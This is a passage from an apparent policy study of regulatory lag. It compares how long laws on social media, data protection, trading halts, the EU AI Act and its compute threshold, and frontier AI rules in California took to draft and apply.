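In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Britain's data regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law. The new regulation permits fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it would have come too late for this case even if it had passed in 20 months, the recent EU average. If companies had then had the same time to prepare, it would have applied only from late 2015, and the consultancy's supplier had collected most of the data in 2014. For the regulation to cover this case, the Commission would have had to propose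 it earlier.

### Laws on social media in Germany, the EU and Britain

Germany tried soft law before passing binding rules for social media platforms. As large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015, ministers complained that Facebook was leaving up posts that were criminal under existing German law. That December, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most complaints within 24 hours. A government-funded test in early 2017 found that YouTube deleted 90% of the criminal content that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The coalition parties introduced a bill in May, and parliament passed it on 30 June, shortly before an election. The law required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours or risk fines of up to €50 million.

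Germany's Network Enforcement Act was quick to draft partly because it created no new speech offences. It relied on the criminal code to define illegal content and added deadlines and complaint procedures. Critics, including the United Nations' expert on free expression, warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe.

| Law | Formal proposal | Adopted | Main duties apply | Drafting time | Application lag |
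|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | 25 January 2012 | 27 April 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 51 months | 25 months |
| German Network Enforcement Act | 16 May 2017 | 1 September 2017 | 1 January 2018 | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| EU Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 | 17 February 2024 | 22 months | 16 months |
| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2022 | 26 October 2023 | 17 March 2025 | 19 months | 17 months |
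| Australian minimum age law | 21 November 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 10 December 2025 | 19 days | 12 months |

The adoption dates are those on which the law received its final signature or royal assent.

The EU's Digital Services Act updated a 2000 directive that protected websites from liability for illegal material they did not know about. Platforms keep that protection but now have duties too. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the first of them had to comply from August 2023. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost five years after proposing the law.

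The drafting time of 19 months for Britain's Online Safety Act was only a small part of the time it took to regulate platforms. The government published a white paper proposing a duty of care for platforms on 8 April 2019 and introduced the bill almost three years later. Four prime ministers held office between the white paper and royal assent. Ministers first planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, then dropped them after objections about free speech. After the Act passed, the regulator Ofcom had to write codes of practice before the duties could take effect. The duties on illegal content applied from 17 March 2025. Those protecting children applied from 25 July, more than six years after the white paper.

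The UK Parliament voted in 2017 to require age checks on pornographic websites, but the government abandoned the scheme in 2019 without bringing it into force. Such checks did not become compulsory until July 2025, under the Online Safety Act 2023. Anyone judging the 2017 law only by when it was adopted would count it as a success.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia passed its law much faster. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 September 2024 that the government would legislate for a minimum age, according to the fact sheet in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024) records that ministers introduced the bill on 21 November. Parliament passed it eight days later. The law required platforms to take reasonable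 steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. Platforms had 12 months to build the systems, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age legislation passed*.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025, but most children stayed on the platforms. A study at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Only about two-thirds had faced an age check, most commonly a photograph or just a question about their age. Between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account. The law did have some effect. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with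 an account fell from 52% to 42%.

The government's research, released in March 2026, had already found that 7 in 10 underage children still had accounts on the main platforms (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). In June ministers proposed doubling the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars and letting the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, demand evidence from companies (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By 20 October the regulator was using its new powers to prepare a court case over five services but had not filed it (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Counted from the March research, the revision lag for those powers was therefore about seven months at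 most.

Stricter enforcement may be starting to work. Stanciuc reports that Meta had removed more than 750,000 accounts by August. By early December the total had reached 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), so about half of the removals came after the government had announced higher fines. However, these are Meta's own counts, and a child who loses one account can open another.

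Bagby and Packin consider a lag over only when the regulatory response is effective. By that standard, Australia's lag has not clearly ended, even though parliament passed the law in eight days. The High Court also heard two challenges to the law in November, from a civil rights group and the forum Reddit.

Parliament passed a much broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. It requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms in advance. Albanese told parliament that the dangers were "unforeseen when the digital world was young" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). This excuse, a version of Collingridge's dilemma, is only partly convincing. Researchers still dispute how much social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, and nobody could have measured that in 2004. But the US Congress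 was worried about children's data in 1998, and in 2015 Australia created a children's eSafety commissioner with power to order the removal of cyberbullying posts.

### How much the start date changes the result

The next table shows the number of years from each of three dates to each law's adoption. For computer crime laws, launch is the date of Scherr's printout, and mass adoption is when a tenth of American homes had a computer. For the American internet laws, launch is the web's public announcement, and mass adoption is when 14% of American adults were online. For the rest, launch is Facebook's opening on 4 February 2004, and mass adoption is when it reached 100 million users in August 2008.

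The date of early harm is the hardest to choose. For social media, it is October 2006, when 13-year-old Megan Meier of Missouri died by suicide after receiving cruel messages from a fake MySpace profile that an adult neighbour had helped to run. For the data regulation, it is November 2007, when Facebook's Beacon programme began showing users' purchases on other websites to their friends. For the American laws, the starting points are the 414s, the Prodigy ruling, a 1996 report by campaigners on advertising to children online, and a 1993 judgment over photographs that users had uploaded without permission.

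| Law | From launch | From mass adoption | From early harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer crime statute, 1984 | 22 | none (law came first) | 1.2 |
| Section 230, 1996 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| US children's privacy law, 1998 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| US digital copyright law, 1998 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Australia's first online safety law, 2015 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| EU data protection regulation, 2016 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
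| German Network Enforcement Act, 2017 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Australian minimum age law, 2024 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

For social media, the law's lag is longer when measured from documented harm than from mass adoption, because the harm came first. A small service can hurt people badly, so a legislature that waits for a large user base may act only after the damage is done.

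The lags are much shorter when measured from the harm that a law's sponsors had in mind. German ministers were reacting to posts from 2015, so their lag was about two years instead of 13.6. British campaigners often cited Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. The Online Safety Act came 5.9 years after her death, less than a third of the lag measured from Facebook's launch. The lag also depends on which platform is used as the starting point. TikTok, one of the main targets of Australia's minimum age law, reached users outside China in 2017, about seven years before the law.

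The end date can matter as much as the start date. Australia's first law written for social media was the 2015 Act, so strictly the enactment lag ends in 2015. Someone who thinks only the minimum age law dealt with the real problem would add nearly ten years to the lag.

Existing law also covered some of the harm in the meantime, though badly. Prosecutors in the Meier case charged the neighbour, Lori Drew, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that breaking MySpace's terms of service was unauthorised access to a computer. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours, but the judge threw the verdict out in 2009. By then Missouri had rewritten its harassment law to cover electronic messages. It did so less than two years after Meier's death, a much shorter lag than for any national social media law in the table.

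### Branwen's estimates

Few people have tried to compare regulatory lags across technologies. In *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), the writer Gwern Branwen searched for figures and found that nearly all the research covered industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance. Branwen therefore made three rough estimates and drew a pessimistic conclusion from them about political control of AI.

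| Technology | Branwen's estimate |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | more than 5 years |
| Self-driving cars | more than 6 years |
| Hacking | about 30 years |

The 30-year figure for hacking does not match the dates Branwen gives. He starts with the discovery of blue boxing in the mid-1960s and ends with the federal statutes of the mid-1980s, a span of about 20 years. A 30-year span would have to run from around 1960 to the raids of 1990, and it would measure the time until enforcement. The estimate also treats telephone fraud and computer intrusion as one technology, although a federal statute already covered telephone fraud.

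The estimate for self-driving cars runs from 2005, when several driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US Defense Department, to a Nevada statute of 2011. Google had lobbied for that statute to get clear permission to test its cars. It is odd to count the law as the end of a regulatory lag, since it was not a late response to a danger. It is not a clear case of regulatory delay either, because Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, concluded in 2012 that automated driving was probably already legal in the United States, and Google had by then driven its cars on public roads for years.

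High-frequency trading means using computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Branwen dates its feasibility to 1998 and its rapid growth to 2005, so by 2013 the lag was either 15 years or eight. Branwen's figure of "more than 5" years is a loose lower bound on both. It could only be a lower bound because Branwen thought that no adequate law existed yet. Branwen mentions German legislation but dismisses Germany as irrelevant to the trade, and says that early American rule changes achieved little. Both judgements are defensible, but the estimated lag depends on them. Branwen correctly forecast that significant regulation was years away. The EU adopted rules on algorithmic trading in May 2014, and they applied from January 2018.

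Three cases picked by one person, each with a different kind of start and end date, are not enough to calculate a meaningful average lag. The estimates are better read as evidence that lags of several years are common when nobody is forced to act.

### The trading halts of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in about five minutes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'* (2012). Stock exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend all trading when prices fall too far. None triggered, because they required the Dow to drop by 10% and it was down 9.16% at its lowest point that day.

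On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes, to give buyers and sellers time to find a sensible price (SEC, 2010). The exchanges could start using the breakers the next day.

The SEC could act without a new statute or a rule of its own because, under a 1934 law, American stock exchanges write their own rules and the SEC approves them, sooner than usual if it finds good cause. The exchanges filed these circuit breaker rules at the SEC's "behest", according to White & Case's *SEC approves stock by stock circuit breakers*. On 18 May the SEC asked for public comments, and it approved the rules 23 days later. Unlike OSHA, it did not have to prove that the rules were feasible across whole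 industries.

There was also little room to dispute what had happened or that it had caused harm. Everyone in the market saw the event at the same moment, the exchanges had records of each trade, and some shares in large companies had sold for a cent. With social media, people had to spend several years proving harm. The exchanges also wanted to restore investors' confidence, and they were few enough that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, could call their leaders to one meeting.

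Regulators also had a model to copy, the market-wide circuit breakers introduced in October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash. That first response took about ten times as long as the later one.

Finally, any mistakes in the SEC's rules would have had limited effects, because the rules were a pilot that covered only 500 or so shares and would expire on 10 December unless the SEC renewed it. Critics pointed out that trading in a share could stop while trading continued in funds based on it. On 30 June the SEC asked for comments on extending the halts to the thousand companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some of these funds, and it approved the extension on 10 September. In 2012, just over two years after the crash, it approved a better design, which blocks trades outside a set price band instead of waiting for a large move. That too began as a pilot, and the SEC did not make it permanent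 until 2019, so even in this case the five-week figure covers only the first attempt.

Social media regulators mostly lacked these advantages. Ofcom had no general power over platforms until parliament granted it, and there was no single day when everyone could see that something had gone wrong. Australia's 2026 revision comes closest to having them, because a regulator already existed and surveys clearly measured the failure.

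The trading halts also did not address the causes of the crash. When regulators published their joint report on it at the end of September 2010, they still lacked a complete record of who had placed which orders. High-frequency traders carried on much as before. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause it.

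## The EU AI Act from proposal to full application

The EU took about 38 months to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law, and the last of its main duties will not apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Developers of frontier models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, although the original proposal gave them none.

### Drafting the Act

The European Commission worked on AI policy for three years before it proposed a law. It published a strategy in April 2018, and an expert group it had appointed issued ethics guidelines a year later. In February 2020 the Commission set out its options for legislation in a white paper. Marcelin and Killmayer (2025), in *AI Act implementation timeline*, count these papers and several parliamentary resolutions as part of the Act's history, though drafting time excludes them all. The European Parliamentary Research Service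 (2024) dates the formal proposal to 21 April 2021, while the official record, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, lists it under 22 April.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission strategy | 25 April 2018 | |
| White paper | 19 February 2020 | 22 |
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 14 |
| Council's negotiating position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
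| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 6 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 6 |

More than half of the drafting time had passed before the Council agreed on its position. Parliament took even longer, partly because its committees disagreed until December 2021 about which should lead. The committees for the internal market and for civil liberties eventually shared the lead.

The Council and Parliament then took only six months to agree. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) shows that lawyers and translators spent much of the last six months checking the text. Both institutions also had to vote on it again.

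The Act passed at first reading, but it took more than twice the 17-month average for such laws.

### What the 2021 text missed

The proposal sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and attached most of its duties to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Makers of chatbots only had to ensure that people were told they were talking to a machine.

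A large language model has no single intended use. Its developer might sell access to thousands of companies, one of which builds a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the proposal, most of the duties would have fallen on that company, which could neither inspect the model's training data nor retrain it.

The drafters of the AI Act overlooked an existing technology whose importance was not yet obvious. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, in June 2020, and companies were building products on it ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholarship, presents the drafting as a case of the pacing problem. It notes that ChatGPT, which appeared on 30 November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had needed four and a half years. But the drafters' oversight is closer to Collingridge's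 problem of early ignorance than to technology outpacing the law.

National governments noticed the omission before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council's talks, drafted a first provision on general-purpose systems that largely exempted them. By the time the Council settled its position, six days after ChatGPT's launch, it wanted to extend some of the high-risk duties to these systems and let the Commission work out the details later.

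Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote separate duties for the models themselves. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hurt European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers:

- Every developer of a general-purpose AI model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
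- Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

If the EU had taken its average of 20 months, it would have signed the Act in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch and without this chapter. Adding the chapter later would have required a second law. The slow procedure helped in this case, but only because ChatGPT happened to launch while the Act was still being negotiated.

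CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a Brussels think tank article published two weeks before the agreement, praises the institutions for behaving like a "learning system" that gradually took in advice. By contrast, Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who led the drafting of the original proposal, complained that nobody seems to have had time to review what the late additions would do, according to ECIPE's *Should the EU pause its AI Act*. In September 2025 he told a Swiss newspaper, "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created" (quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*).

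Mazzini has a point about the lack of review. The Commission published its impact assessment with the proposal in 2021, so the assessment could not have covered a chapter that negotiators wrote in 2023. But the chapter is short and leaves most of the detail to later documents that are easier to correct. The negotiators also had information that the Commission had lacked in 2021, since hundreds of millions of people had tried the technology by 2023.

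### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) gives most of the original dates. The application lags below are measured from the Act's signature to the date each duty is currently due to apply.

| Duties | Original date | Current date | Application lag |
|---|---|---|---|
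| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | same | 8 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | same | 14 months |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | same | 26 months |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 42 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 50 months |

The prohibitions came first because they need little preparation. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition at work and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet among them. Even so, the Commission did not publish its guidelines on what the prohibitions mean until two days after they took effect.

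The high-risk duties will apply to uses such as hiring, exams and credit scoring, and to AI in products such as medical devices. In both cases, the time between signature and application will now be longer than the time the EU took to draft the law.

The sequence was faster for frontier models. Their developers' duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, or a little over five years after GPT-3's. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may have withdrawn many of those models by then.

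In the first year that the rules on general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, when it and national authorities also began to enforce other parts of the Act, including new transparency rules (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

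### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives little detail on how. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The experts began work in September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and only three weeks before the duties applied.

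Ten months is quick compared with most drafting times for binding rules in the EU and the United States. The experts did not need a majority in Parliament or the Council, and a developer that disliked the result could refuse to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

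The code gives its signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, meaning a technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, but following the code creates no such presumption.

Parts of the code also needed further explanation, which suggests that soft law can arrive quickly and still leave companies unsure what to do. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, but the European Commission did not publish its report on how to interpret it until October 2026, more than 15 months after the code appeared. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, monitor it or check that the controls work, and turns these roles into a checklist.

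### The missing standards

The EU relied on harmonised standards for high-risk systems, as it usually does for toys, lifts and other products. Legislators write general requirements, such as "accuracy" or "human oversight", and engineers from industry and other groups work out how to meet them. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, organise this work for AI.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. They reported significant delays in September 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that in April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026.

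Two months later the European Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gave the two bodies ten weeks to deliver standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed that deadline too. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a September presentation on the standards work, gives the new deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic but is not the date in the decision.

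The presentation attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject and the need for agreement among representatives from more than 20 countries. Many of the experts who joined had never written a standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

The Act's design may have made the work harder. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit point out that the Act combines product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights, and warn that this can fail if lawmakers ignore the differences between the two traditions. In its request, the Commission told the standards bodies to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, but engineers cannot test whether a hiring tool treats people fairly enough the way they can test how much weight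 a lift cable holds.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the earlier public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore be published with known objections unresolved.

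The first standard followed in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). That was almost 41 months after the original request, so the EU took longer to produce one standard for the Act than to draft the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the other standards were still under development.

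Faster work could also be harder for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The missing standards have little direct effect on frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to the code of practice instead.

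### The amendment of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 (Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*), and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators hoped to reach a deal in late April but could not agree on how the Act should treat products that already have their own safety laws (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

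Sources disagree about when the amendment became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates its adoption to 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. Both presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have applied.

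| | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Drafting time | 1,149 days | 231 days |

The amendment took a fifth as long as the Act. It was a much smaller law, and the negotiators had to finish by a fixed date. If they had missed it, companies would have faced obligations that most politicians in Brussels no longer wanted to enforce that year. The only comparable deadline for the original Act was the European elections of June 2024.

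The correction took longer than its drafting time suggests. CEN and CENELEC warned of serious delays in September 2024, so the revision lag was about 22 months. Officials were openly considering a postponement by June 2025 but did not propose one for another five months.

The same regulation bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Its revision lag depends heavily on the start date. The lag is seven years if counted from June 2019, when an app called DeepNude that "undressed" photographs of women appeared, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. But the law followed about six months after an international scandal around New Year 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make large numbers of such images. It passed that quickly partly because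 a bill amending the Act was already before Parliament.

### Readings of the postponement

The regulation gives practical reasons for the new dates. Standards and official guidance were late, and so were many of the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies. The European Union says that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs too much, and that postponing them would leave the level of protection unchanged.

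Critics who think the Act is too strict wanted more than a delay. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* argues that the law "raced ahead" of a clear need, and few other countries copied it. ECIPE recommends halting the Act and writing a better one, if Europe needs one at all. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

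The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) responds to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's call for a pause. It argues that a pause exposes design flaws without repairing them, and that the EU should instead build in ways of tracking the law's effects and adjusting it. Civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

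The official defence is reasonable where it concerns the missing standards. Companies can comply without a standard, but they must then decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that a regulator agrees. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones.

The claim that protection stays the same is much weaker. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Under the regulation, a company that has sold one unit before that date may also keep selling identical units. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet the high-risk requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design. The 16-month postponement can thus become a permanent exemption for such products, although systems intended for public authorities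 must comply by August 2030. AI companies update their software often, so the exemption may matter less for them than for makers of machines with a fixed design.

Another postponement is possible. The Commission had proposed to start the duties a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but it repeats the original arrangement, in which the duties applied on a set day whether or not the standards were ready.

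None of this changed the timetable for frontier models. Developers' duties and the power to fine developers took effect on the original dates. The postponement is good evidence that the EU found it hard to implement detailed rules for thousands of different products, but much weaker evidence about its ability to supervise a few large developers.

### Delegated acts and the AI Office

The drafters expected the Act to become outdated, so they let the Commission update certain non-essential parts of it through delegated acts, which do not require a new legislative procedure. The Commission consults experts and adopts the delegated act, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

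| The Commission can change by delegated act | Only a new law can change |
|---|---|
| The list of high-risk uses | The list of prohibitions |
| The compute threshold for systemic-risk models | What developers of those models have to do |
| The criteria for designating such models | The dates on which duties apply |
| The documents that developers have to keep | The maximum fines |

The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

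Delegated acts could shorten some revision lags from years to months, but the Commission could not have used them to make either of the main changes of 2026, banning the sexual images and postponing the high-risk duties. It must review the list of prohibitions every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but can only propose additions. The objection period is also a small part of the time a delegated act needs. Preparation may take much longer, as with American workplace rules, and has no deadline.

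The AI Office, a part of the Commission set up in early 2024, is a more flexible tool. It supervises general-purpose models across the EU. The original Act already let it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The 2026 regulation made that authority exclusive, with some exceptions, and extended it to systems built on a model from another company in the same group and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When supervising such systems, the Office's staff can inspect offices, copy records and order companies to give access to their AI. The original Act also lets the Commission test the models themselves. The AI Office therefore has better access to facts than the American workplace safety regulator.

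The office also needs people who can use that access. The regulation says that the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but sets no number and leaves the budget to later negotiations. The recital on this point calls for enforcement "within reasonable timeframes".

On 16 November 2026 the office presented a survey of recent AI progress to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. According to Uuk, the survey covered new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The officials were clearly following the technology, but this was only the forum's second meeting, more than two years after the Act entered into force, and it was still adopting its rules of procedure.

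### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. An amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule is called a compute threshold. For a language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. Some recent models use only a part of their parameters for each token, and N is then the number they use.

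| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

In December 2023 the threshold singled out GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others. It has since aged in two opposite ways.

The Act's computation threshold has become over-inclusive because developers buy more and better chips every year. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training computation. A model as capable as GPT-4 is no longer exceptional, as it was in 2023, but the Act still presumes that it poses a systemic risk if its developer used enough computation to train it.

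The threshold has also become under-inclusive, because developers have learned to get more from the same computation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, developers in December 2026 could match a December 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using about 23 times less compute (2^(36/8)). The estimate is very uncertain. The factor would be about 6 with a halving time of 14 months, and about 150 with a halving time of five months. At any of these rates, a fixed threshold would miss models it was meant to catch.

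DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided an early example in January 2025. It made its R1 model by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests, and its total training compute was well under half the threshold.

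Under the Act's recitals, all computation meant to improve a model before its release counts toward the threshold, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts just as ordinary training does, and a developer that uses ten times as much computation for it moves closer to the threshold.

The training total leaves out computation during use, which is a more serious gap. A reasoning model usually gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer, and a company can run many copies of it together. Two models on the same side of the threshold may therefore differ greatly in what they can do once their owners use more computation to run them. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, causes a similar problem. The recitals count the computation used to produce those answers but do not mention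 the much larger amount used to train the large model.

These methods have made the threshold a poor measure of capability, but it probably still covers the leading models. Their developers have combined the new methods with larger training runs, so the models exceed 10²⁵ many times over. The threshold mainly misses efficient models slightly behind the frontier, including ones that anyone can download.

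The Commission can deal with some of these cases without changing the number. It may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is harmless. The Commission has also used guidelines to fill a gap in the Act. In July 2025 it announced that it would generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations. This figure is not in the Act, and the Commission can revise it without asking Parliament.

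Legislators amended dozens of the Act's provisions in 2026, but the 47 recitals explaining the changes do not mention the compute threshold. The legislators may have decided that the Commission's existing powers were enough, or they may have been busy with the August deadline.

A compute threshold is still worth keeping because a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The Act uses this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A fairly crude number is good enough for an early warning, but it works badly if officials treat every model below it as safe, and worse each year they leave it unchanged.

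## Frontier AI rules in the United States, China and other jurisdictions

California drafted its law on frontier AI in under nine months, and China drafted its generative AI measures in three. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off public access to two leading models with a single order, which it withdrew after 18 days. All three actions were much faster than the EU's AI Act, which took 38 months, but each covered less.

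### State laws in the United States

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Both houses passed it within seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes significant pushback from industry and counts the shutdown duty among the most controversial parts. None of the later state bills it examined included that duty.

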